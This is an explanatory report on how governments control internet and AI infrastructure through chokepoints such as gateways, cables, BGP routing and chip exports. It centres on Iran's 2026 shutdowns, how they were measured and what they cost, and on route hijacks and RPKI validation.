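# How well states can control digital systems through physical chokepoints, and what this means for AI

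## What physical chokepoints do digital systems have?

Digital systems such as email, banking and chatbots depend on radio masts, cables, routers and data centres, nearly all of which are located in some country and owned by a company or government. A chokepoint is a place or supplier that much of a flow of data or goods must pass through and that is hard to replace, so whoever controls it can block or monitor the flow. Governments have used chokepoints to shut down the internet, filter it and keep data inside their borders. Since 2022 the United States has also used its position in the chip industry to limit who can buy the processors that run artificial intelligence (AI).

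How well a government can control a network through physical chokepoints depends on the network's layout, who owns the equipment and what the government wants to stop. Shutting off a whole country's connection is far easier than blocking one app.

### One request, from phone to chip

Suppose a person in Cairo types a question into a chatbot app, and the American company that runs the app answers it from a data centre in Frankfurt.

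The phone first has to turn the name that a person or app uses into the numeric address that network equipment uses. It does this through a worldwide directory called the Domain Name System. In *Five Destabilizing Trends in Internet Governance*, the internet-governance scholar DeNardis points out that almost every use of the internet needs this lookup, and that the directory's hierarchical design makes it a chokepoint for blocking or monitoring. By default the phone sends its lookups to a server that its provider runs, and an Egyptian provider has to follow Egyptian orders about what that server returns.

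The question then goes by radio to a mast. Masts and local lines make up the access network, which serves homes and businesses directly. The network's owner may be a private or foreign company, but it needs an Egyptian licence and keeps its equipment and staff in Egypt, so Egypt has about as much authority over it as a state ever has over a business.

An access provider cannot reach the whole world by itself, so it pays a transit provider, a network whose customers are other networks, to carry its traffic further. Governments that want control tend to prefer this layer. *The Architecture of Digital Repression* (Poetranto, 2026) gives two reasons. A single order to a transit provider covers the many access providers it connects, and fewer users complain because most don't know that transit providers exist. China, Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates allow only state-owned companies to provide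 transit. In Egypt, the state-owned Telecom Egypt provides both access and transit. In 2020 it directly supplied 28% of the country's internet addresses and was also the leading transit carrier, according to *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues, 2021). A country's international gateway is the network or networks through which its traffic enters and leaves.

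From the gateway, the question enters a submarine cable. About 300 such cables carried 97% of intercontinental internet traffic, according to a 2013 figure cited in *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Groups of telecom companies own many cables, and large technology companies own a growing number. Egypt has authority over the landing station on its coast, and a European state has authority over the one at the other end. No state has territorial authority over the open seabed between them.

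An American company's data center in Frankfurt is subject to American law as well as German and EU law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 gives the US government access to data that American companies hold abroad, as Ortiz Freuler notes in *Infrastructural power* (2025). The act has wide reach because Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure (computing that customers rent over a network) in 2024.

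The last stop is a chip. The American company Nvidia probably designed it, a factory in Taiwan probably made it, and US export rules limit where it may go. The chip runs a model, which consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. During training, the developer runs the model over vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model. One answer takes little computing, but a popular service produces a great many. Compute is the processing power used for both training and inference. Because chips differ, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals the power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Unlike everything else on the route, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the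 file can copy it.

Egypt can block a user's question to the chatbot at the DNS lookup, the mobile mast, the gateway or the cable landing station, but it has no control over the chip that processes the question. The United States can give orders to the chatbot company and restrict sales of the chip, but it has no control over a mast in Cairo. Germany could close the data centre, but the company would presumably move the work to another one.

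### Announcing a route and carrying the traffic

The internet consists of many separate networks, called autonomous systems, each run by a single operator such as an internet provider, a university or a large company. Geoff Huston's *BGP in 2025* (APNIC, 2026) counted about 77,900 of them at the start of 2026, of which only 11,400 carried traffic for others. *The Politics of Routing* (2016) explains that a customer network pays its provider for transit, while operators that consider each other equals often exchange traffic for free.

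These networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A router at the edge of one network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. Each neighbour compares the announcement with those it already has, enters the best path in its forwarding table and passes that path on, with itself as the next step. Withdrawals spread the same way. A router that loses its preferred path looks for another in its stored announcements, and if it finds none, it withdraws the route too. Once no path is left anywhere, the addresses drop out of routing tables worldwide.

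BGP does not check that a network announcing a route actually forwards traffic along it. Huston describes how a router that falls behind on its updates may keep advertising "ghost" routes to addresses that nobody can reach any more. An operator can deliberately produce the same effect with a null route, a router setting that silently discards traffic while the addresses still look reachable to other networks.

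A government can impose an internet blackout by having its operators either withdraw their BGP route announcements or keep announcing the routes and discard the traffic. Anyone can see a withdrawal, because public collectors record BGP messages around the clock. If operators discard traffic instead, those records look normal, and an outsider has to send test traffic to detect the blackout. Discarding traffic also allows exceptions, because an operator that filters at its own routers can let a bank's traffic through and drop everyone else's, whereas a withdrawal removes a whole block of addresses.

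### Why so much traffic passes so few places

In the 1990s many people thought that states would be unable to control the internet. John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told governments in a 1996 declaration: "You have no sovereignty where we gather." President Bill Clinton said in 2000 that Chinese control of the internet would be like nailing Jello to a wall. Ortiz Freuler distinguishes Barlow's claim that governments *should* stay out from Clinton's claim that they *could not* get in. The activist John Gilmore, quoted by Farrell and Newman, gave the engineering argument for Clinton's view: "Net interprets censorship as damage, and routes around it."

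Gilmore's line is a fair description of BGP wherever a second path exists, because a router that loses one route looks for another. But second paths are often missing, especially at national borders.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues studied 75 countries, with about a billion internet users in total, whose networks depend on paid transit for their foreign connections. They scored each network that carries traffic into a country on a scale from 0 to 1. From observation points outside the country, they looked at the route to every block of addresses inside it. They gave each network on that route the block's share of the country's addresses, divided by the number of steps between the network and the block. They then added up each network's shares and averaged the totals over the observation points. A network that directly serves half the country's addresses thus scores 0.5, as does one that is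 two steps away from all of them. Dividing by the number of steps allows for backup routes, which outside observers are more likely to miss the further they look from the destination.

In 34 of the 75 countries, a single network could see traffic bound for more than 40% of the addresses. Cuba's top network scored 0.96 and Turkey's 0.17. In 36 countries, the top scorer had ties to a submarine cable. The figures count addresses, which only roughly represent people or traffic, and they leave out countries that have many direct foreign connections and are presumably less exposed. The scores measure a network's ability to watch or tamper with traffic, not whether it does so.

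The internet as a whole is similarly concentrated. *Few Throats to Choke* (2018) traced paths from networks around the world to popular websites and found that more than 90% of them passed through at least one of just 30 networks, out of about 55,000 at the time.

Nobody planned this concentration, which Farrell and Newman attribute to ordinary commercial motives. A new network gains most by connecting where many others already do, and each arrival makes the same spot more attractive to the next. The journal Limn gives the examples of Miami and Fortaleza, Brazil, where cables could come ashore at many places along the coast, but operators find it much easier to connect with everyone else in one zone. Once such a hub exists, a company that wants to leave has to persuade many others to leave too.

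### From hub to instrument

Scholars were already describing deliberate use of this layout in the 2000s. DeNardis argues that the places where engineers and companies coordinate the internet are also political "points of control". This idea is broader than a chokepoint because it includes technical standards and social media companies' terms of service, which shape what people can do online even where alternatives exist. *Governance by Infrastructure* (DeNardis and Musiani, 2014) describes a shift from governance *of* the infrastructure to governance *by* it, in which states and companies that cannot easily control content itself use the equipment that carries it. Even in Washington the older optimism faded, and the Council on Foreign Relations eventually declared that "the era of the global internet is over."

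Farrell and Newman turned the observation into a theory of power between states, which they call weaponized interdependence. A state with physical or legal authority over a hub that others cannot avoid can cut them off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, emphasizes the bargaining advantage that the state gains.

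In this theory, a state needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the hub's owner, in addition to its position in the network. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service through which some 11,000 financial institutions arranged payments in 2016. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and have countries expelled from it. American law also let the United States collect information from the companies at the centre of the internet, but no American institution could order those companies to cut another country out.

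Farrell and Newman disagree with an older school, led by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, about how long such an advantage lasts. The older school expected several competing hubs, and expected imbalances to even out gradually as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman accept that networks may change in the long run, but hold that they reinforce themselves in the short and medium term.

Brazil's experience partly supports both. Most of its traffic to Europe used to run through American landing points, where the US National Security Agency collected data, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Brazil then sped up EllaLink, a direct cable to Europe planned since 2012, with financial support from the EU. The cable avoided the American landing points. Ortiz Freuler lists building around a point of control as one of six strategies that governments use against one they dislike. The others are to neutralize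 it with open protocols, break it up by law, share out its governance, secretly take it over, or split off a smaller piece at home. Over the same years, though, American companies' hold on storage and content grew, so the United States may have gained influence over the servers while losing it over the cables.

A national gateway gives a government power over people at home, while a global hub gives it power over foreigners. Very few states control a global hub, and in AI there may be even fewer. Komaitis (2026), in *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon*, argues that AI is more centralized than the early internet economy was, with a few mostly American firms controlling advanced computing, chip design and leading models. The essay is an opinion piece and offers no figures for this.

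### What makes a chokepoint strong

Having few operators helps a government most, because it can then give a few orders instead of hundreds. Some governments achieve this by owning the operators. When Gamero-Garrido and colleagues combined all the state-owned networks in each country, Ethiopia, Cuba, Libya and Yemen scored between 0.90 and 0.97, while Colombia, Turkey, Mongolia and Ecuador scored between 0.01 and 0.12. Iran routes its foreign traffic through a state-controlled gateway for the same reason.

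Those few operators also have to be hard to replace quickly. A new ocean cable takes years to plan and lay, while a user can switch to another website in seconds. A state also can only control what it can find. A landing station or a large data centre is difficult to hide, but a satellite dish is easier to hide, and a copied file of model weights is easier still.

Finally, the owner has to be within the state's legal reach. State ownership is one way to ensure this, but it isn't necessary. Private companies and research institutes built much of the Russian internet, and the government later gained control through laws. Poetranto describes how Russian providers must install, at their own expense, surveillance equipment that the security service controls. In Myanmar, the military junta that took power in 2021 forced operators to install interception technology. The Norwegian company Telenor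 and the Qatari company Ooredoo left in 2022, but their networks remained in the country under buyers linked to the military.

### Denying, selecting and observing

Control over a network includes at least three separate powers: stopping a flow altogether (denial), stopping only part of it (selection), and learning who is using it and for what (observation).

Denying service, blocking selectively and observing use are separate powers, and a government can have one without the others. An operator that runs a gateway can deny service with a few changes to its routers. To block a single chatbot, it must first identify that chatbot's traffic, which is difficult when the traffic is encrypted or shares addresses with other services. Encryption also limits what the operator can observe, although the operator can still see which addresses are communicating and how much data they exchange. The gap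 between denial and observation is wider for chips, because a state that can refuse to sell a chip doesn't learn from that power what buyers compute on the chips it has already sold.

Six tests make it possible to compare measures as different as a blackout and an export ban:

- Reach is the share of the targeted use that a measure stops.
- Leakage is the share of the targeted use that continues anyway.
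- Selectivity is how well a measure stops what the state wants stopped while leaving the rest working.
- Speed is the time between the order and its effect.
- Durability is how long the effect lasts once users, sellers and other governments adapt.
- Cost is what the measure takes from the state that imposes it, and from everyone else.

Suppose a government blocks a chatbot with a million users, and 300,000 of them keep using it through virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted tunnels to servers elsewhere. The block's reach is then 70% and its leakage is 30%. Getting around a block in this way is called circumvention. If the block also knocks out a payment service on the same addresses, its selectivity is poor, and the lost payments count as a cost. A full blackout can reach almost everyone within minutes, but it takes hospitals and banks offline along with protesters. A ban on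 chip exports leaves hospitals online but works slowly, because chips already delivered keep running.

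## How completely can a government cut a country off, and at what cost?

A government that controls its country's international gateways can stop nearly all internet traffic across the border within a few hours. Iran did this twice in 2026. During the first weeks of the second shutdown, less than 1% of the country's normal traffic got through. Few governments go that far. Most recorded shutdowns affect a single region, and most last a day or less.

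*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio), a report from the digital rights organization Access Now, lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 of them, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11. Armed conflict set off 125 and protests 64.

### What the counts measure

Access Now counts as a shutdown any deliberate disruption of more than an hour that makes the internet, or a platform where people can message each other, unusable for some group or place. This includes full blackouts, deliberate slowing of connections, blocks on apps such as WhatsApp, and airstrikes on telecom equipment. Each decision by someone in authority counts once, so a ministry's order to cut access every morning of an exam season is one shutdown, while five snap decisions by a government during a month of protests are five. Access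 Now counts a platform block again each year it stays in place.

The total is therefore a poor guide to how much access people lost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat* puts Myanmar at ten or more local shutdowns on almost every day of 2025, which would come to thousands over the year. Access Now itself thinks that hundreds of local shutdowns in Myanmar have gone unrecorded since the coup. India's figure is high partly because courts have made the authorities publish their shutdown orders. With so many shutdowns missing from the count, a rise from 304 to 313 is too small to mean much.

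The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, uses the same definition but applies narrower rules. In early 2026, its *Internet Shutdowns* page listed only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025. Under its *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology*, blocking a service counts only if it is nationwide and affects one of the country's ten leading web services. The methodology excludes outages caused by malicious activity, while Access Now includes cyberattacks and bombing if it can attribute them to someone who meant to cut people off.

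According to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), 83% of national shutdowns lasted a day or less, and the longest lasted 102 days. Many of the short ones were meant to prevent cheating in exams. Governments, mainly in Algeria, India, Iraq and Syria, ordered 85 exam shutdowns in 2024 and 59 in 2025. A nationwide exam shutdown takes almost everyone offline but may do little to prevent cheating, since a student with a hidden earpiece can still take an ordinary phone call. Regional shutdowns can last far longer. Ethiopia's Tigray region was offline for about 819 days during the country's civil war, and India restricted access in Jammu and Kashmir for more than 550 days.

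### Egypt withdraws its routes

Egypt is the best-known early case of a government ordering a whole country offline. In late January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egyptian operators withdrew nearly all their BGP routes, and the country stayed offline for about five days. Withdrawing routes cuts off whole blocks of addresses, which makes it hard to keep a ministry or a bank online. Libya also shut down its internet that year, for nearly six months.

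Iran's government has spent more than a decade working on that problem.

### One gateway, and a network behind it

Almost all of Iran's international internet traffic passes through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). The research institute IPM, which brought the country its first international connection in the 1990s, still runs a separate gateway, mainly for universities. Other Iranian operators depend on TIC for international access, so the government can cut them all off through that one company.

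The January 2026 cut fits this. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compared how many devices in Iran responded to probes from outside the country before and during the blackout. The number fell by 98.7% at state telecom companies, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. If each operator had carried out its own cut, these figures would probably have differed more.

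The National Information Network, a domestic network behind the gateway, keeps Iranian services connected to each other when the foreign link is down. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the monitoring company Kentik, mapped an early version from inside the country in 2012 with the researcher Collin Anderson. Madory (2026) explains in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that Iranian operators used private addresses, the kind a home router gives to phones and laptops, and passed traffic for them between their own networks. The public internet doesn't carry traffic to private addresses, so outsiders can't connect to a device that has only a private address, but Iranians can still reach it when the gateway is shut.

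A domestic network is meant to make a shutdown less disruptive for the people who order it, by keeping government offices and essential services working while the public loses access to the outside world. But in January 2026 Iranian authorities took down the domestic network as well, together with many phone services. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), from Georgia Tech's outage-monitoring project IODA, cites the monitoring group Project Ainita, which took this as a sign of haste.

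### From withdrawn routes to discarded traffic

IODA's comparison and Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, cover the earlier cuts and the start of the last one. With the later measurements added, the sequence looks like this:

| Start | Occasion | Length | BGP routes | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests over fuel prices | About 5 days near-total | Partly withdrawn | Domestic network, for most people |
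| September 2022 | Protests after Mahsa Amini's death in custody | About 100 hours, spread over two weeks of nights | Small nightly dips | Fixed lines |
| June 2025 | War with Israel | 4 days to 2 weeks, depending on the source | Still announced | Domestic network, approved users |
| January 2026 | Protests over the economy | 7 to 20 days, depending on the source | Still announced, except IPv6 | Almost nothing at first |
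| February 2026 | US and Israeli airstrikes | 86 to 88 days | Still announced, except IPv6 | Domestic network, approved users |

To measure the change, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka calculated what share of the address blocks allocated to Iran other networks could see announced in BGP. The share is usually 80–88% rather than 100%, because Iranian operators hold some blocks in reserve or use them only within Iran. In November 2019 it fell from 85.1% to 62.3% and then to 54.7%, as operators withdrew about 440 blocks. It stayed within its usual range during the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns.

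Two details make the switch look less clean. In 2019 the blackout began on the evening of 16 November, but the share was still about 85% on 17 November, so operators were apparently blocking traffic before they withdrew many routes. For 2022, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka took their route snapshots at 3:30 a.m. Iranian time, outside the nightly mobile curfew, whereas IODA, which checks routes every five minutes, recorded dips during the curfews. The evidence that Iran can black out the whole country while leaving its main routes in place is much stronger for 2025 and 2026.

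In Madory's account, TIC began withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer kind of internet address, at 11:42 UTC on 8 January 2026. Few people would have noticed, because IPv6 carried less than 1% of Iran's incoming traffic. At 16:30, traffic on the older IPv4 addresses began to fall sharply, and by 18:45 it had almost stopped. TIC then disconnected from some of its foreign transit providers, including Russia's Rostelecom, and from all the networks with which it exchanged traffic for free. Even so, about 98% of Iran's IPv4 address space remained visible in BGP.

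The whole operation took a little over two hours. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that the next one, on 28 February, came in two steps almost five hours apart. When a government exerts control through a single gateway, one fault may also undo that control. On 12 March service came back for 40 minutes while routing was unstable at a major fixed-line operator, and Madory suspects that the fault briefly removed the block on that network.

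It isn't clear exactly how TIC discards the traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka attribute the shutdown to null routes, but their tests can't distinguish a null route from a firewall that drops packets. Cloudflare (2026), which sees a large share of web traffic because many sites use its servers, suggests the cause is filtering or an allowlist (a rule that blocks everything except approved services or users). The effect on people without an exemption is much the same in each case.

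### Three instruments, three different pictures

An outsider can measure a shutdown by looking for devices that respond, reading the routes that networks announce, or sending test traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka used all three methods to study the 2026 cuts, and each was misleading on its own.

The company Censys scans the whole internet daily, contacting addresses and recording which ones respond. Before the January cut, it found about 935,000 responding addresses, or hosts, in Iran. That fell to about 19,000 by 24 January. In the second cut, it fell to between 10,000 and 11,000 from late March to early April, roughly 1% of normal. Turkey, used as a comparison, had no such collapse.

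The 1% doesn't measure the share of Iranians still online, because a host may be a router or a server, and many phones can share one address. Most of the hosts that stayed visible belonged to infrastructure, such as the core of the mobile network, hosting companies, the state backbone and TIC's gateway.

Some of the surviving hosts had never been behind the gateway. ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, accounted for about 1,000 of them, but about 98% of the observed routes to it led through equipment abroad. SabaIdea, which runs the video site Aparat, had 5 of its 15 address blocks on a British-based delivery network, and TIC could not have blocked those without disrupting that network's other customers. The scan therefore overstates what survived inside Iran. Traffic figures also suggest a similarly deep cut, since Kentik and Cloudflare both estimated that less than 1% of traffic remained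 in the early weeks.

The BGP records looked almost normal throughout the blackout and the reconnection. From April to mid-June, the announced share stayed between about 85% and 87%.

For the active tests, computers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York repeatedly tried to contact one fixed address in each announced block, 4,417 addresses in all. During the cut, about 97% of the attempts got no reply. Addresses that are unused or behind a firewall don't reply either, so this figure doesn't measure how complete the blackout was. Most of the addresses still didn't reply after service returned.

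On 26 May, the same 430 or so blocks changed state within about 18 hours as seen from all five cities, and the share that could be reached rose from about 2% to 10.5%. A jump like that is hard to explain unless someone lifted the restrictions centrally.

After each reconnection, though, the Censys count rose to more than 3 million hosts, about 3.6 times the number before the cuts. Nearly 90% of these hosts responded on port 5353, which printers and similar devices use to announce themselves on a local network, and all of those responses were empty. The higher count is therefore not good evidence that Iran was better connected than before the blackouts.

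Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested the suspicious addresses by querying all 256 in each of 20 blocks. When they sent the queries from four of the five cities, about 93% of the addresses replied. The replies were byte-for-byte identical and came even from reserved addresses that no device can hold. A query for a made-up name got no such reply. They concluded that equipment at Iran's gateway was forging the answers, which means most of the 3 million hosts are not real.

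The same forged replies had raised the count from about 11,000 in early April to 73,000 by 19 May, in the middle of the blackout. An analyst who had only the scans would have reported a gradual recovery. It is unclear whether anyone set up the equipment to mislead outside observers or whether the replies are a by-product of filtering.

### Why the dates differ

Sources report that Iran's second internet shutdown of 2026 lasted 86, 87 or 88 days. Kentik's data show that most traffic vanished at 07:06 UTC on 28 February, and Cloudflare's show that it began to climb steadily at 12:00 UTC on 26 May, 87 days and about five hours later. The Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026) reported a matching count of 2,093 hours from the monitoring group NetBlocks. Counting both the first and last calendar days gives 88.

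Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days because they start on 1 March. Censys keeps a host that has stopped responding on its list for up to 72 hours, marked for removal. On 28 February it marked about four times as many Iranian hosts as usual, and on 1 March the marked share reached 99%. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka treat 28 February as partial enforcement. If they had used the raw host count and ignored the removal marks, they would have put the start on 2 March.

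The January cut is harder to date because traffic returned and dropped again several times before it recovered more fully. Everyone agrees that the cut began on 8 January. Aceto and colleagues end it after ten days, on 18 January, when the first traffic returned, though most of that traffic soon disappeared. Cloudflare recorded another return on 21 January that lasted little more than a day, a brief one on 25 January, and a fuller recovery from 27 January. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the end to 25 January. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) gives a length of nearly 20 days, while New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* gives about seven days.

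In its August 2026 report, the Internet Society counts Iran's two cuts as a single shutdown that began on 8 January and was still going on, which would make it more than 200 days long. Its tracker marks a shutdown as over only when traffic is back to at least 80% of its earlier level. Iran had reached about 60% by 28 May, according to Kentik data in Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026).

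That same week NetBlocks put Iran's connectivity at 86%. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) explains that NetBlocks measures whether devices can connect, while Kentik measures how much data moves. Filterwatch, which monitors internet policy in Iran, believes the authorities created the gap on purpose, so that automatic monitors would report a recovery while users could still do little. The low traffic per device is consistent with that, but also with the account of TIC's chief executive, who said service takes several days to recover after such a long disruption. A week later ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) still described connections as extremely slow, although officials had declared access fully restored.

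Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, points out that Libya's blackout in 2011 lasted about twice as long as Iran's, which some reports called the longest in history. The Internet Society's records for 2019 to 2025 also include a national shutdown of 102 days. Iran's blackout affected far more people than Libya's, since its population of about 90 million is some 15 times Libya's in 2011. Madory considers Iran's arguably the largest communication outage a government has ever ordered.

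### What a day offline costs

Most estimates start from the size of the digital economy. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) reports a calculation by its fact-checking project, Factnameh. The International Monetary Fund estimates Iran's annual output at about $371 billion, or roughly $1 billion a day. Officials put the digital economy at about 4% of that, so the shutdown puts about $40 million a day at risk.

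The Iranian government's own figure is close to this. In late January 2026 the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the damage at 5,000 billion tomans a day, which was about $38 million at the official exchange rate and $32 million on the free market. At an intermediate rate of 140,000 tomans to the dollar, the damage comes to $35.7 million a day, or about $3.1 billion over 86 days. That is about 0.8% of a year's output.

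Hashemi also put the loss for what he called the core of the digital economy at 500 billion tomans a day, a tenth of the total. So the result depends far more on which businesses are included than on the exchange rate. He didn't publish the calculation behind either figure, and he said the economy minister thought the true damage was greater.

Business leaders gave higher estimates. In April Afshin Kolahi, who heads a commission at Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put the direct damage at $30–40 million a day and the total, including indirect losses, at $70–80 million. Over 86 days, that total comes to $6.0–6.9 billion, or 1.6–1.9% of annual output. But the indirect losses don't seem to have been measured separately. Kolahi said they were about as large as the direct damage, which just doubles the direct figure. The chamber also represents companies that wanted their connections back.

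The Factnameh formula can overestimate or underestimate the cost of a shutdown. It assumes that the whole digital economy stopped, although some domestic services kept running and some customers presumably postponed their purchases or went to a shop. It also leaves out factories, universities and exporters that need the internet but are not part of the digital sector. According to a deputy minister, the digital share of the economy had already shrunk from 4.72% to about 4%. If earlier shutdowns caused part of that decline, they also lowered the formula's estimate of what the next one would cost.

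International calculators also produce widely different estimates. NetBlocks's uses a similar method, multiplying output by a digital share and by the length of the shutdown. The Internet Society's uses statistical relationships between past shutdowns and economic results, and its totals are far smaller. In early 2026, it estimated that all shutdowns worldwide had cost $82.9 million over the previous 12 months. At the Iranian minister's rate, four days of Iran's June 2025 shutdown alone would have cost $143 million.

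These estimates will be difficult to check against economic data. Iran was under bombardment for part of the second cut and under sanctions throughout, so a fall in output can't be attributed to the blackout alone. In a national survey that a presidential aide published in May, 47.5% of respondents reported harm to a business or to their income, 36.1% reported disruption to their studies, and about 16% said the restrictions had made no noticeable difference to their lives. The government had a reason to publicize these results, because it was defending its decision to reconnect at the time.

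The losses were also very uneven. Many Iranians had been selling through Instagram and Telegram because they couldn't afford to rent a shop. A programmer quoted in Gulf Today's *Greetings after 88 days* (2026) said such people had "lost everything" and would have to start again with debts and without their customers. A national total of 0.8% can include many such cases. It also leaves out anything without a price, such as being unable to find out whether relatives had survived an airstrike.

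### Does the cost limit how long a cut lasts?

Regional shutdowns last longer on average than national ones, but this could be true even if governments never considered the cost. People often argue that national shutdowns stay short because they are so expensive, and the Internet Society similarly says that regional ones last longer because they do less economic and reputational damage. But many of the shortest shutdowns are meant to stop cheating in exams, so governments have no reason to continue them once the exam is over. Many of the longest regional shutdowns took place in wars, where governments often didn't depend on the income or support of the people who lost access.

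Iran's shutdown in 2026 is a harder test. The government estimated that the shutdown was costing tens of millions of dollars a day, yet kept it in place for nearly three months. It lasted at least three weeks beyond the April ceasefire, which suggests that war was not the government's only reason for accepting the cost.

Officials had said that the shutdown protected the country against cyberattacks and denied intelligence to its enemies. It is doubtful that it did. The communications minister later said that about 500 communications sites had come under attack during the war. Filterwatch takes this as proof that cyberattacks continued despite the shutdown, though the minister may have meant physical sites that were bombed.

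The state could lower the cost for those whose complaints mattered most. The domestic network was running again, and from April selected businesses could buy a connection to the outside. Madory argues that every such exception relieves pressure on the government to end a shutdown. If so, the pressure depends on how much of the economic cost falls on people who can get the decision changed, rather than on the total. In Iran, that share was shrinking as the weeks went by.

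The damage from the cut may still have helped to end it. President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a special committee on 12 May, which voted 9 to 2 on 25 May to restore access. The next day, as the connection was coming back, an administrative court suspended the committee after a complaint from four men. One of them, Rasoul Jalili, sat on the council that normally sets internet policy and had argued on television for a permanently controlled internet. The government continued restoring access anyway and used the survey of lost income and disrupted studies to defend itself.

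Another possible explanation is that officials who had distrusted the April ceasefire felt safe enough to reconnect, because negotiators appeared close to a more lasting truce that week. The public record doesn't show which consideration persuaded the nine who voted yes.

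## Can a state steer and filter traffic without cutting it off?

A government can disrupt protesters' communications without taking its banks offline by acting on only part of the traffic. It can reroute traffic, or install equipment along the route that drops some of it and lets the rest through. Both methods work, but they often affect people the government didn't mean to target. In spring 2026, Russia made the messaging app Telegram almost unreachable without a VPN, and pro-government channels lost more of their audience than opposition channels did.

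### How a false route diverts traffic

BGP has no built-in check that a network holds the addresses it announces. In a hijack, a network announces someone else's addresses, and other networks may accept the route and send it traffic meant for those addresses. A false route diverts the most traffic when it covers a smaller block of addresses than the true one, because routers always use the most specific route they have.

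In 2008 Pakistan wanted to block YouTube at home. YouTube was announcing a range of 1,024 addresses, and its website used three of them, all in one quarter of that range. According to RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, Pakistan Telecom announced that quarter as its own at 18:47 UTC on 24 February. Inside Pakistan, this would have sent the country's YouTube traffic to the company, which could then discard it. But its foreign transit provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to other networks. The announcement reached its full spread within two minutes, and routers around the world were sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan.

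YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. At 20:07 it announced the same 256 addresses as Pakistan. This produced a tie, so routers used other rules, such as preferring the shorter path, and Pakistan kept some of the traffic. Eleven minutes later YouTube announced the two halves of that block separately. Any router that received those announcements sent traffic back to YouTube, but most did not receive them. One of the halves reached only 21 of the networks that share their routes with RIPE NCC, compared with 105 for the full block. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the Pakistani routes. Its failure to filter them had let a domestic order take effect worldwide.

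Governments have repeated the mistake several times since. Madory (2026), in *When Local Blocks Go Global*, calls these incidents "intentional, but also accidental", because the operator means to hijack the addresses at home but not abroad. On 16 June 2026 India ordered a week-long block of Telegram to stop fraud around a medical entrance exam. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, points out that Telegram is easy to block by routing because it runs its own network with its own addresses. The Indian carrier Rcom began announcing Telegram's addresses at 07:17 UTC, and the routes leaked abroad. Telegram responded by announcing smaller address ranges, as YouTube had, and that afternoon Rcom hijacked those too.

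This time the damage abroad was slight. Only 1.6% of the sources from which Kentik collects BGP data saw the main false route.

### What route validation stops

The difference between 2008 and 2026 is mostly route validation. Under the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of an address block publishes a signed record of which autonomous system may announce the block and the smallest piece of it that system may announce. Other networks can then compare each announcement with the records and reject any that conflict. This protects a block only if its holder publishes a record and the networks along the way check it.

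Twitter's experience is close to a controlled test of whether publishing route records limits the spread of false routes. During Myanmar's coup in February 2021, a local provider trying to obey a blocking order leaked a false route for Twitter and disrupted the service around the region. Twitter then published records for all its routes. A year later, a Russian provider, RTComm, hijacked the same block of addresses for 45 minutes, but the false route did not spread far, according to *BGP hijack of Twitter by Russian ISP* (Madory, 2022).

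Networks have been quicker to publish route records than to check routes against them. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that records covered 57.1% of the older IPv4 address blocks in March 2025. A count quoted in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) put coverage at about 66% in July 2026. China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% in under four months of 2026. But measurements that Ipregistry cites found that only 12.3% of networks were fully protected and 36.2% did not check routes at all. Many of the largest carriers do check, so an invalid route rarely reaches more than a third of the internet, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The Indian leak spread because Rcom's only transit provider and two other Indian networks did not check routes.

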